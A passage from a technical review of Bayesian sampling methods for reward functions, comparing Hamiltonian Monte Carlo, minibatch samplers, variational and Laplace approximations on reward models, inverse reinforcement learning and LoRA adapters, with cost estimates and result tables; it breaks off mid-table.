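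On a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11.2 million weights, SMILE classified 91% of test images correctly with the guardrail and 10% without it, which is chance level for ten classes. But unlike HMC's test, the guardrail doesn't preserve the posterior. It discards about 2% of steps regardless of their quality, and because it compares each step's error with recent ones, a chain whose errors are all large will still accept most steps.

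### How the samplers compare

Sommer and colleagues tested pSMILE on a ResNet-18 fitted to CIFAR-10 and on a vision transformer with 22 million weights fitted to Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. They compared it with deep ensembles, SGHMC and cyclical SGLD, which repeatedly raises its step size to explore and lowers it to collect samples. Each method used eight networks or chains on CIFAR-10 and four on Imagenette. The log probability is the average log probability assigned to the correct label. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so a lower score is better.

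| Network | Method | Log probability | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | 0.155 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% | 0.126 |
| | SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | 0.139 |
| | pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.4% | 0.126 |
| Vision transformer | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.9% | 0.337 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | −0.782 | 76.4% | 0.333 |
| | SGHMC | −0.784 | 75.8% | 0.344 |
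| | pSMILE | −0.771 | 77.3% | 0.311 |

On the ResNet-18, all the samplers beat the deep ensemble. Cyclical SGLD was marginally ahead of pSMILE on log probability, accuracy, F1 score and a measure of how well confidence identifies errors, though these differences were within the variation between repeated runs. The two tied on the Brier score and on AUROC, a measure of how well the predictions separate the classes. Sommer and colleagues are therefore slightly generous in saying that pSMILE matches or outperforms its rivals on every metric.

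pSMILE led on every measure for the vision transformer, but only at the best step size, 0.15. At 0.10 its log probability fell to −0.893, behind both other samplers, and at 0.20 to −1.059, behind the deep ensemble.

The third network was nanoGPT, a small language model with 10.8 million weights that predicts a modernized Shakespeare text one character at a time. SGHMC did best, with a perplexity of 4.26, compared with 4.30 for pSMILE and about 4.45 for the deep ensembles. Perplexity is roughly the number of characters the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With a step size ten times too large, SGHMC's perplexity rose to 10.9, while pSMILE's stayed at 4.45. Cyclical SGLD was not run on this task.

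Sampling took about 10% longer than training for the ResNet-18 and 2.6 times as long for nanoGPT. Each ResNet-18 chain took 15,000 steps on batches of 512 images, equivalent to about 300 passes through the data at two gradients per step. A single full-batch HMC sample took 70,248 passes on a network forty times smaller. The short chains are unlikely to have explored as much. They more likely stayed near a trained network, and the different starting points supplied the rest of the variety. One pSMILE chain was 88.6% accurate on average, compared with 85.4% for one trained network and 91.4% for eight chains.

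In a separate test, a single chain moved freely between 25 Gaussian peaks, but the peaks were close together. According to the energy calculation for two Gaussians, about 38% of ordinary HMC trajectories could have crossed between neighbouring peaks, so the test is weak evidence that a chain could move between a network's separated modes.

### What is left of HMC's guarantee

HMC's accept test preserves the posterior at any step size, but the faster samplers preserve it only in limits that no real run reaches. SGLD and full-batch microcanonical dynamics need vanishing steps, and SGHMC at any practical step size also needs an accurate estimate of the gradient noise. pSMILE needs vanishing steps and equal noise in every direction after rescaling. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains because they rescale each weight separately, which ignores correlations in the noise. They also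 treat the scales as locally constant, which omits a correction term. They consider some bias of this kind unavoidable for minibatch samplers.

pSMILE's rescaling method worked with symmetric heavy-tailed noise in the ten-dimensional tests, but with skewed noise its bias began to grow once the skewness passed about 0.3. Gradient noise from preference data could easily be more skewed than that, because pairs that the model already ranks correctly contribute almost nothing to the gradient and a few misranked pairs can dominate a batch.

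A sampler without the accept/reject test can also diverge where HMC would only reject the proposal. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that unadjusted Langevin sampling diverges when U grows faster than a quadratic, as it can in a deep network. Existing convergence proofs for SGLD assume that U doesn't grow this fast, but the squared-error loss of a network with just two linear layers does.

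The usual diagnostics don't detect this kind of bias. Chains with the same step size and batch size share the same distortion, so they can agree and give an R-hat of 1.00. Sommer and colleagues also warn that a high held-out log probability needn't mean an accurate posterior. A more direct check is to halve the step size or double the batch size and see whether the standard deviations of the reward gaps change. If they do, part of the reported uncertainty comes from the sampler's settings.

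Losing the guarantee matters less for a large network than for a small one, because the guarantee holds only in the long run and even the 2021 HMC chains hadn't explored the full range of predictions. On these results, a faster sampler looks like a better choice than a deep ensemble when the two take similar computation. The spread of the sampler's predictions is best treated as an improved ensemble estimate and checked against held-out comparisons.

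### Reward models with billions of weights

The largest network in these comparisons has 22 million weights, and the largest reward models in *RewardUQ* have 32 billion, about 1,450 times as many. Computation alone doesn't explain the gap. Under the same assumptions as the HMC estimate, one accelerator would take about five days to run 15,000 pSMILE steps on batches of 128 pairs for a reward model with 8 billion weights, compared with 21 years for one HMC sample. But nobody has shown that 15,000 steps are enough at that size, or that the guardrail and the rescaling still work.

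Software is less of an obstacle than it was. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) introduces a PyTorch library that includes minibatch samplers and applies it to language models. In the paper's framework, lowering the temperature to zero turns a sampler into an optimizer. A deep ensemble is a set of samplers at zero temperature, and a small modification makes the ensemble converge to the posterior in the long run.

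Some researchers already draw samples around much larger trained models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies SGLD to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about 9 billion weights. It samples from

p(θ) ∝ exp(−βnL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²),

where θ* is the trained model, β is the inverse of the temperature, and γ sets how tightly the samples stay around θ*. The purpose is to correct biases in the reward model. The samples show how the model responds to small changes in its training data, and the study doesn't use them as error bars.

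Hitchcock and Hoogland argue for working on this local problem, since global convergence is out of reach. They tested five samplers on deep linear networks, for which theory gives the exact rate at which the volume of good weights shrinks as the permitted loss approaches its minimum. The best was a version of SGLD that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. It recovered useful local information in models of up to about 100 million weights. The benchmark doesn't test whether the spread of predictions is right.

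Other studies use the same approach to trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) treats averages over a large network's full posterior as intractable, so it samples near the trained weights instead. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples only the attention weights in its language-model experiments and tunes the product βn as a single setting.

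That tuning is the main obstacle to interpreting local samples as reward uncertainty. Along a direction where the average loss has curvature κ, the samples have a variance of about 1/(βnκ + γ). Where the comparisons provide no information, κ is zero and the variance is 1/γ, which the user chose. Where they are informative, the width depends on β. The theory behind Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark takes β proportional to 1/log n. With a proportionality constant of 1 and 80,000 comparisons, the temperature 1/β is about 11 and the standard deviations are 3.4 times those of the ordinary posterior. Centring the distribution on θ* also uses the comparisons twice, once to find θ* and once in the loss. Local samples can still show which responses have less certain rewards, but a developer who wants calibrated error bars would have to set the scale using separate data.

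## Reward functions with few parameters

Full-data HMC is practical for reward functions with a few hundred parameters. Researchers have used it on rewards inferred from demonstrations and on scores fitted to comparisons, with up to about 900 parameters. At this size, a chain can run for thousands of iterations on one machine, and its samples can serve as a reference for judging faster methods.

### Linear rewards in robotics

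Roboticists have sampled reward posteriors for years, usually with Markov chains simpler than HMC. Their rewards are weighted sums of hand-written features, and the robot learns the weights from a user's comparisons. Katz and colleagues sampled four such weights for simulated driving. *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024) applies the same approach to a four-legged robot that shakes hands. The user compares two handshakes at a time, and a Metropolis–Hastings chain updates the weights on features of the robot's motion.

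The features limit what such a reward can express. Katz and colleagues therefore added a fifth feature, computed by a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and about 600 weights. This feature improved predictions of held-out choices for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. But they trained the network by ordinary gradient descent, so the posterior included no uncertainty about its weights.

That division of labour is common. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) note that Bayesian methods have worked for linear and Gaussian-process rewards but are rarely used for neural ones. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the difficulty of sampling many weights each time the program chooses the next comparison.

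### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

The clearest measurements of what HMC adds come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of from comparisons. The learner sees which action the expert took in each state. A common assumption is that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability

p(a|s) = exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the total future reward the expert can expect after taking action a and acting optimally from then on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. The number α sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with αQ in place of the reward.

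The prior is defined over rewards, but computing the likelihood requires Q-values. PolicyWalk, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, proposes a new reward function at each step of a Markov chain and has to work out the optimal behaviour under it before accepting or rejecting the proposal. It may have to solve thousands of these planning problems in a run.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, moves through the space of Q-values and recovers the rewards from them. When the number of states is finite and the learner knows how actions change the state, each evaluation of the posterior density has four steps:

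1. Take the current vector Q, with one entry for each state and action.
2. Find the best action in each state, and build the matrix P of probabilities of moving from each state–action pair to the next one.
3. Compute the rewards as R = (I − γP)Q.
4. Multiply the prior density of R by det(I − γP) and by the likelihood of the demonstrations.

Suppose an action has a Q-value of 12 and always leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the action's immediate reward is 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3. Computing Q-values from rewards takes much longer, because each Q-value depends on the best Q-value in the next state, which in turn depends on the state after that.

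The determinant in the fourth step accounts for the change of variables, since a region of Q-values and the matching region of rewards have different volumes. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to the samples. They also replace the abrupt choice of the best action with a smooth approximation. This makes every operation differentiable, so HMC can use the gradient without solving a planning problem.

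### How much of the speed came from gradients

Bajgar and colleagues also wrote a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC, which lets us separate the benefit of gradients from the benefit of working with Q-values. They timed all three samplers on small grids in which an agent walks to a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The reward depended only on the state, so there was one unknown per state. The table gives the seconds of computation per effective sample.

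| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, HMC made PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and switching to Q-values made sampling a further 24 times as fast. Reaching an effective sample size of 400 would take about 27 hours with the original PolicyWalk, 2 hours with the HMC version and 5 minutes with ValueWalk.

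The benefit of HMC grew with the number of unknowns, as expected from the scaling theory, and was negligible with nine states. The factor of 13 may overstate how much gradients help, because the original PolicyWalk only moves between neighbouring points on a fixed grid of reward values, and a well-tuned random walk might have done better.

The larger speedup came from reducing the computation needed for each evaluation of the posterior. This required an exact formula linking Q-values to rewards. A reward model that scores text has no comparable formula, and its likelihood already depends directly on the rewards, so there is no planning problem to avoid.

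### What the samples looked like

On the nine-state grid, the goal had a reward of 10 and the obstacle a reward of −30. Bajgar and colleagues generated 50 demonstration steps and gave each reward a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The HMC samplers drew 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps, and R-hat was at most 1.01 for every reward. ValueWalk's samples matched a million draws from PolicyWalk, which were much more correlated.

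The posterior was far from Gaussian. The obstacle's reward had a strongly skewed distribution, and its joint distributions with other rewards had sharp edges. The expert might walk to the goal because it is rewarding, or because reaching it ends the episode and so avoids penalties elsewhere. The goal's reward could therefore be negative, but only in samples where other rewards were negative too. Separate error bars for each state would miss this dependence.

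They compared these samples with AVRIL, a faster method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021. AVRIL uses variational inference, which picks the best-fitting member of a simple family of distributions, in this case independent Gaussians for each reward. Some of AVRIL's distributions were so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under them.

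AVRIL learns a single estimate of the Q-values, and because R = (I − γP)Q, a fixed Q implies a fixed R. The spread in its rewards therefore comes only from how loosely AVRIL ties them to that estimate. The original AVRIL also ignored how actions lead from state to state, so it learned nothing about the obstacle, which the expert never visited. A version that used these transitions fixed this second problem.

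### Small networks on control tasks

For continuous states, ValueWalk represents the Q-values with a neural network and samples all of its weights. Bajgar and colleagues tried it on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. The networks had one hidden layer of 8 units for the pole, one of 16 for the pendulum and two of 24 for the spacecraft. If each network takes the state as input and gives one Q-value per action, the three have about 60, 160 and 900 weights.

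ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, mostly on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, whereas AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. But ValueWalk reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations and gave more sensible probabilities when data were scarce. With one demonstration of the spacecraft task, AVRIL gave the expert's held-out actions an average log probability of about −10, which corresponds to one chance in 20,000, even though there were only four actions to choose from.

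These runs give weaker evidence about the exact posterior than the grid experiments do. The continuous version computes each reward from the single next state observed in the data and leaves out the determinant, so the chain samples an approximation to the reward posterior. The paper reports R-hat for the small grid but not for these networks, whose hidden units can be ordered differently in each chain. Tuning the sampler's mass matrix as well as its step size might have reduced the running time.

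### Exact samples as a yardstick

A slow sampler is still useful for checking faster methods. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) used ValueWalk this way to test QVIRL, a new variational method. QVIRL fits a joint Gaussian to the Q-values, which keeps their uncertainty and correlations, and derives the rewards from the Q-values.

The test used 100 random grids of 64 states, with five short demonstrations on each and 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. In the table, a return of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best possible behaviour under the true reward. The last column is for a cautious policy that maximizes the average return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards.

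| Method | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Return when optimizing the average reward | Worst-10% return of the cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 | 62 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 | 50 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 | 14 |

QVIRL's intervals were as well calibrated as those of the exact sampler, and its ordinary policy did nearly as well. QVIRL fell further behind in the last column, which depends on the tail of the posterior. ValueWalk has an advantage there because its own samples define the worst cases. Still, a developer who wants to guard against unlikely but damaging errors in a reward should check the tails of a fast method's posterior separately.

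AVRIL's intervals were much too narrow even though the team had tuned it on ten extra grids to match ValueWalk. Its results are very sensitive to the setting that ties rewards to Q-values. On a separate nine-state grid, setting it to 0.2 gave standard deviations below 0.2 in five states where the correct values were between 40 and 64. Raising it to 0.5 shrank almost every standard deviation to nearly zero, and lowering it to 0.1 returned the posterior to the prior.

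In the test on 100 random grids, the true rewards were drawn from the prior, and the simulated expert behaved exactly as the likelihood assumes. The test therefore measures how well each method approximates a correct posterior, but it doesn't show how good the intervals would be for a real person. When the team gave QVIRL the wrong value for the expert's reliability, overestimating it generally did more harm than slightly underestimating it.

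QVIRL can also learn Atari games from raw pixels, which current MCMC methods for this problem are far from being able to do. On smaller problems, the same group has used HMC to decide what to ask the expert next. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restarts NUTS after every new demonstration, with 100 warm-up steps and then 200 to 1,000 samples. The group also tried Chan and van der Schaar's variational approach, but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions.

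### Several orderings behind one set of choices

Researchers have also used HMC to sample preferences fitted directly to comparisons. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The items in the last set, along with human answers, came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

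The language models' choices often formed cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. These cycles were too frequent for random noise around a single ranking to explain, but a mixture of rankings can explain them. If a model follows the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce.

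The study therefore used a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

p(i preferred to j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)].

The sum runs over orderings k. Each ordering has a weight π_k, a score θ_ik for each item i, and a probability α_k of choosing by coin flip. The study allowed up to five orderings. The 50 scores in an ordering must sum to zero, so 49 are free. With five orderings, five coin-flip probabilities and four free weights, the model has 5 × 49 + 5 + 4 = 254 unknowns.

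The gradient takes little compute because the likelihood depends only on how often each item beat each other item. There are 1,225 pairs, so each gradient takes the same amount of computation whether a pair has ten comparisons or ten thousand. Preference datasets for language reward models rarely allow this reduction in compute, since most responses appear in only one or a few comparisons.

### How well the mixture fits worked

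Chawla and colleagues ran NUTS with four chains for each of 29 combinations of dataset and respondent. Each chain had 6,000 warm-up steps and 4,000 kept draws, which they relabelled afterwards. To reduce label switching during warm-up, they tuned the step size and a diagonal mass matrix on one chain and copied them to the others.

A fit passed only if it had no divergent transitions, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size of at least 100. Four of the 29 fits failed. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a stricter minimum effective sample size of 400. The checks also covered only the mixture weights and noise levels, not the individual item scores, so a fit could pass even if its scores were poorly estimated.

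For the human Moral Machine data, the posterior split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, gave priority to law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives, often over children and pregnant women. A single reward would average these two orderings into a ranking that matches neither. However, because the model draws a new ordering for every comparison, the fit can't show whether different people hold different orderings or each person switches between them.

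Many different mixtures can produce similar win rates, so convergence alone doesn't establish that the orderings are real. The team tested this by generating data from known orderings and fitting the model to them. With one ordering, the estimated scores matched the true ones almost perfectly. In an example with five, the correlation was still 0.95, but the model estimated the less common orderings less accurately and underestimated the noise. The model failed to recover the orderings when many of them were similar or when most choices were random.

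The paper concludes that recovery is reliable for up to four orderings, although its listed tests cover one, two, three and five. The fits for two language models exceed that range, with an effective number of orderings of nearly 4.9 out of a maximum of five. These models may follow more orderings than the mixture could represent, and the narrow interval around one of the estimates, 4.86 to 4.91, doesn't account for that possibility.

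In five-fold tests on held-out pairs, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-life questions. These gains support using more than one ordering, but we can't tell from them how many there are.

Each mixture fit was allocated four processor cores for 8 to 24 hours, or 32 to 96 CPU-hours. Many jobs finished early, so these are upper limits. The 720 synthetic fits were allocated 17,280 to 51,840 CPU-hours in total, more than twice the allocation for all the other statistical work combined. Anyone planning to use HMC on a multimodal preference model should allow compute time for this kind of checking as well as for the final run.

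The mixture assigns scores to 50 fixed items and cannot score a new joke or moral dilemma. A reward model needs a function that applies what it learned from one response to others. Replacing the item scores with such a function would add its weights to the unknowns, and counting wins would no longer save computation.

### When exact sampling is worth the time

In these problems, a gradient over all the data took little computation, and the researchers knew enough about the structure to simplify the sampling by deriving rewards from Q-values, removing an arbitrary constant from the scores, or relabeling interchangeable orderings. The posteriors were also skewed, strongly correlated or multimodal, so a single Gaussian could have been misleading. HMC is most useful when all three conditions hold.

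Hamiltonian Monte Carlo added little in a study by Zhou and Biyik. They fitted small reward networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, to 68 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour. One method they tested ran NUTS on the final layer only. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, tracks a Gaussian over 200 combinations of the network's weights and updates it after each comparison with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking changing quantities. NUTS took 780 minutes and PreferenceEKF took 12. The two methods showed no statistically significant difference in how well they predicted held-out choices over the run.

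Most of the 780 minutes probably went to overhead in the implementation, such as recomputing the whole network or restarting the sampler after every answer, rather than to HMC itself. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the reward is linear in the final layer's 64 weights. The program can then add up the features of each behaviour once in advance, and a gradient over 68 comparisons takes about 17,000 arithmetic operations. The experiment ran about 32,000 NUTS iterations. Even at 1,000 gradients per iteration, a processor doing a billion operations a second would finish in about ten minutes.

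The two methods tied in accuracy, so exact samples from the posterior over one layer's weights don't necessarily give better accuracy than an approximate posterior that covers more of the network. The tie also doesn't show that the final layer's posterior was Gaussian, because the methods modeled uncertainty over different sets of weights.

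## Sampling only the last layer or an adapter

Full-data HMC is practical for the last layer of a reward model, however large the network beneath it. In the standard design, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* describes it, a pretrained language model turns a prompt x and a response y into a vector of features φ(x, y). A linear reward head then turns the features into a score:

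r(x, y) = wᵀφ(x, y).

If the developer freezes φ, only w is left to sample. For a language model with 8 billion weights, w typically has about 4,096 entries, one per feature.

### A posterior with one peak

For each comparison, let z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) be the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the other. The reward gap is then wᵀz, and differentiating the negative log posterior U twice gives its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian:

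H(w) = λI + Σ σ(wᵀz)(1 − σ(wᵀz)) zzᵀ.

No term in the sum has negative curvature in any direction, so the curvature of U is at least λ everywhere. This property, called strong log-concavity, guarantees a single peak with no barriers to cross.

Convergence proofs for HMC cover this case. The posterior over w has the same form as the posterior in logistic regression with a Gaussian prior, which *Rapid Mixing of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on Strongly Log-Concave Distributions* (Mangoubi and Smith, 2017) gives as an example. The paper's bound on the mixing time grows as the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature. For a simple implementation, the number of gradient evaluations grows as √d.

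The curvature ratio can be large. Suppose λ = 1, the differences z have an average squared length of 1, and there are 80,000 pairs. Since σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4, the data add at most 20,000 to the total curvature. If this is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each direction gets about 5 and the ratio is about 6. If a tenth of the 20,000 falls in one direction, the ratio could reach about 2,000.

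A mass matrix can remove most of this difference. A full matrix is impractical for a million weights, but for 4,096 weights it has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 MB. The developer can set it to the Hessian at the peak, which an accelerator can compute in a few seconds.

### Four minutes of sampling

The language model has to process each response only once. With 1,000 tokens per pair and the speed assumed for the whole-network estimate, one accelerator computes the features for 80,000 pairs in about 53 minutes. The differences z form a table of 80,000 × 4,096 numbers, which takes up 1.3 GB at 32 bits per number.

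Each gradient multiplies this table by w to get the reward gaps, then multiplies the table's transpose by a vector of 80,000 errors. The two products take about 1.3 × 10⁹ operations, roughly three billion times fewer than a gradient over the whole network. Reading the table from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. At 2 TB per second, reading it twice takes 1.3 milliseconds, so 200,000 gradients take about four minutes. With 50 leapfrog steps per trajectory, that gives 4,000 draws. If the draws are nearly independent, their effective sample size is about ten times the 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

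Scoring is also fast. Once the language model has computed φ for a new response, scoring it with 400 samples of w takes only 400 short dot products. Scoring a million responses therefore still takes about 5.6 hours, compared with 93 days for 400 samples of the whole network.

### Bayesian REX

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) sampled a linear reward on learned features for Atari games, a method they called Bayesian REX. For each game, they trained a network on 12 ranked demonstrations to produce 64 features of the screen. The training combined the rankings with tasks that needed no labels, such as predicting the next state or the time between two states. They then froze the features, summed them over each demonstration, and sampled the reward weights w from the Bradley–Terry posterior.

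Random-walk Metropolis, with w kept at length 1, drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. The standard Bayesian method for learning from demonstrations would have needed more than ten hours of agent training on a GPU for each sample.

The samples were far from independent. The 12 demonstrations yield 66 comparisons, but differences between 12 feature vectors span at most 11 dimensions, so the comparisons leave at least 53 of the 64 directions unconstrained. Most runs used a proposal standard deviation of 0.005. In an unconstrained direction, successive draws then have a correlation of about 0.9992, and 200,000 steps are equivalent to roughly 80 independent draws. HMC with a Gaussian prior would suit this problem better, since each gradient takes very little computation.

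Brown and colleagues used the samples to judge how well different agents played. The table compares partly trained agents with agents that never act (or, in Breakout, never release the ball). It also includes an agent trained on the most probable reward function.

| Game and agent | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
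| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, the idle agent ranks first by mean, but its low 5th percentile reveals the problem. In Breakout, the idle agent's 5th percentile is well above that of the agent that truly scored 401. Brown and colleagues explain that the best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings didn't rule out rewards that favoured hitting only the lower bricks. After they added one ranked game from each of these two agents and sampled again, the 5th percentile rose to 289 for the good agent and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. The low percentile had correctly indicated where labels were missing, but it couldn't be used to distinguish good unfamiliar behaviour from bad.

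### When a Gaussian is good enough

This posterior is easy to approximate for the same reasons that it is easy to sample. With many comparisons per weight, it is close to a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the peak with covariance H⁻¹, may then be as good as the samples. Even in the earlier example, where A won three of four comparisons under a prior of variance 1, it gives a standard deviation of 0.72, which is close to the exact value.

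It does badly when the data can be ranked perfectly. Suppose A wins all four comparisons and the prior for the reward gap has a standard deviation of 10. Very large gaps then fit the data as well as moderate ones, and the posterior has a long right tail.

| | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 4.5 | 4.3 | 15% |
| Exact posterior | 9.1 | 5.8 | 0.25% |

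Reward heads can easily be in this situation, because when there are fewer comparisons than features, there is almost always some w that ranks every training pair correctly. A narrower prior reduces the error because it cuts off the tail.

Sampling could also help with nonlinear heads. A head with one hidden layer of 128 units on 4,096 features has about 525,000 weights, and its posterior can have several modes. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) notes that a Laplace approximation can assign probability to regions where a network's true posterior has little, and that samples from it usually predict poorly even for small models. HMC is still practical here because the head runs once per response instead of once per token. A full-data gradient takes about a millisecond at the speed assumed earlier, or perhaps ten in 32-bit arithmetic. Even a trajectory of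 70,248 steps, the length used for ResNet-20, would take roughly one to ten minutes.

The approximation can also fail for a model of individual raters. Suppose each rater has their own weights, equal to the shared w plus a personal deviation with an unknown standard deviation τ. Unless the prior rules out small τ, the joint density grows without limit as τ and all the deviations shrink to zero together, so there is no proper peak on which to centre a Gaussian. HMC can sample this model if the developer writes each deviation as τ times a standard normal variable and samples that variable instead.

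Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied the Laplace approximation to a head of about 512 weights on a language model with 70 million weights. They used it to choose which pairs of responses to label, and another reward model supplied the labels in place of a human. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model trained with their best setting predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences, compared with 56.1% when pairs were chosen at random, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, it reached 63.5% in a single run, compared with 54.9% for random choice.

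These gains are weak evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates. In the larger test, the best setting gave no weight to the variance of the predicted preference when choosing the second response, although the first still came from a posterior draw. Cercola and colleagues also trained about 6 million weights in the last two layers, so the approximation covered only a tiny part of what the model had learned from the comparisons. They measured accuracy but not calibration, and didn't check the Gaussian against exact samples. That check would have been informative in the smaller test, which had fewer than three preference comparisons per weight. By the operation count above, computing 200,000 gradients for it would take about ten minutes on a processor doing a billion operations a second.

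### Adapters still need the whole network

A LoRA adapter lets the features change too. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r is small, often 8. In *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025) report 4.48 million adapter weights on a language model with 7 billion weights.

*C-LoRA* (2025) describes MCMC over millions of LoRA weights as requiring too much computation. This is partly because of the number of weights, but also because each gradient still requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole network for every response. Skipping the gradients of the frozen weights saves about a third of the work, so for the 8-billion-weight model, one leapfrog step takes 1.8 hours instead of 2.7. With 70,248 steps, a sample would take 14 years instead of 21.

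Sampling fewer adapter weights barely reduces the computation needed for each gradient. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks several Bayesian methods for adapters, including one that puts a distribution on only r numbers per adapted matrix. An HMC chain over those few hundred numbers would still need a pass through the full network for every gradient. Scoring also needs a separate forward pass for each adapter sample.

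### Rotating the factors

Adapters also have a continuous symmetry. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A),

so replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves every reward unchanged. A Gaussian prior with equal variances penalizes most of these changes, but a rotation preserves the sizes of both factors and so has no effect on the prior either. At rank 8, there are 28 independent ways to rotate. With 64 adapted matrices, the posterior is exactly flat along 1,792 curved directions.

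Rotated copies have no barriers between them, unlike the permuted copies of a hidden layer. Nirwan and Bertschinger (2019), in *Rotation Invariant Householder Parameterization for Bayesian PCA*, study the same symmetry in a simpler model. They found that NUTS explored the whole ring of equivalent solutions for a 5 × 2 weight matrix, but they warn that larger matrices need many more samples. They removed the symmetry by rewriting the matrix using variables that a rotation doesn't affect.

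A chain's position on the ring doesn't affect the reward, but the ring is curved, so the narrow directions of the posterior turn as the chain moves along it, and a fixed mass matrix fits only one part. Stretching the factors causes a different problem because, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out, equivalent pairs of factors can have very different local geometry. If the data fix a single product ba near 1, the curvature from the data is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 but 9.1 at a = 3, b = 1/3. The largest stable step is therefore about half as long at the second point, although both points give the same reward.

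A simple remedy is to fix B at its trained value and sample only A. If the columns of B are linearly independent, each product BA then corresponds to exactly one A. However, the samples leave out any uncertainty about B.

Gaussian approximations break the symmetry. Doyle and colleagues prove that if an approximation gives each of the r directions a different variance, the only symmetries left are reorderings and sign flips. That makes the directions interpretable, but such a Gaussian can cover only part of a ring. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) suggests that a purely Gaussian posterior may be too restrictive for language models and uses a more flexible family of distributions.

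### Minibatch sampling of adapters

Using minibatches avoids computing the gradient over the full dataset. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, sampled adapters for two models with 4 billion weights. One answered science questions from OpenBookQA, and the other answered yes-or-no questions about medical images from SLAKE. To limit the effect of extreme gradients, their method takes a kind of median of three minibatch gradients and adds a clipped correction from a fourth.

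The table gives accuracy and the average log probability of the correct answer. Temperature scaling is a non-Bayesian method that divides an ordinary model's outputs by one number tuned on validation data.

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA log probability | SLAKE accuracy | SLAKE log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.4% | −0.617 | 89.2% | −1.070 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | −0.293 | 89.2% | −0.278 |
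| Deep ensemble | 91.6% | −0.459 | 90.0% | −0.660 |
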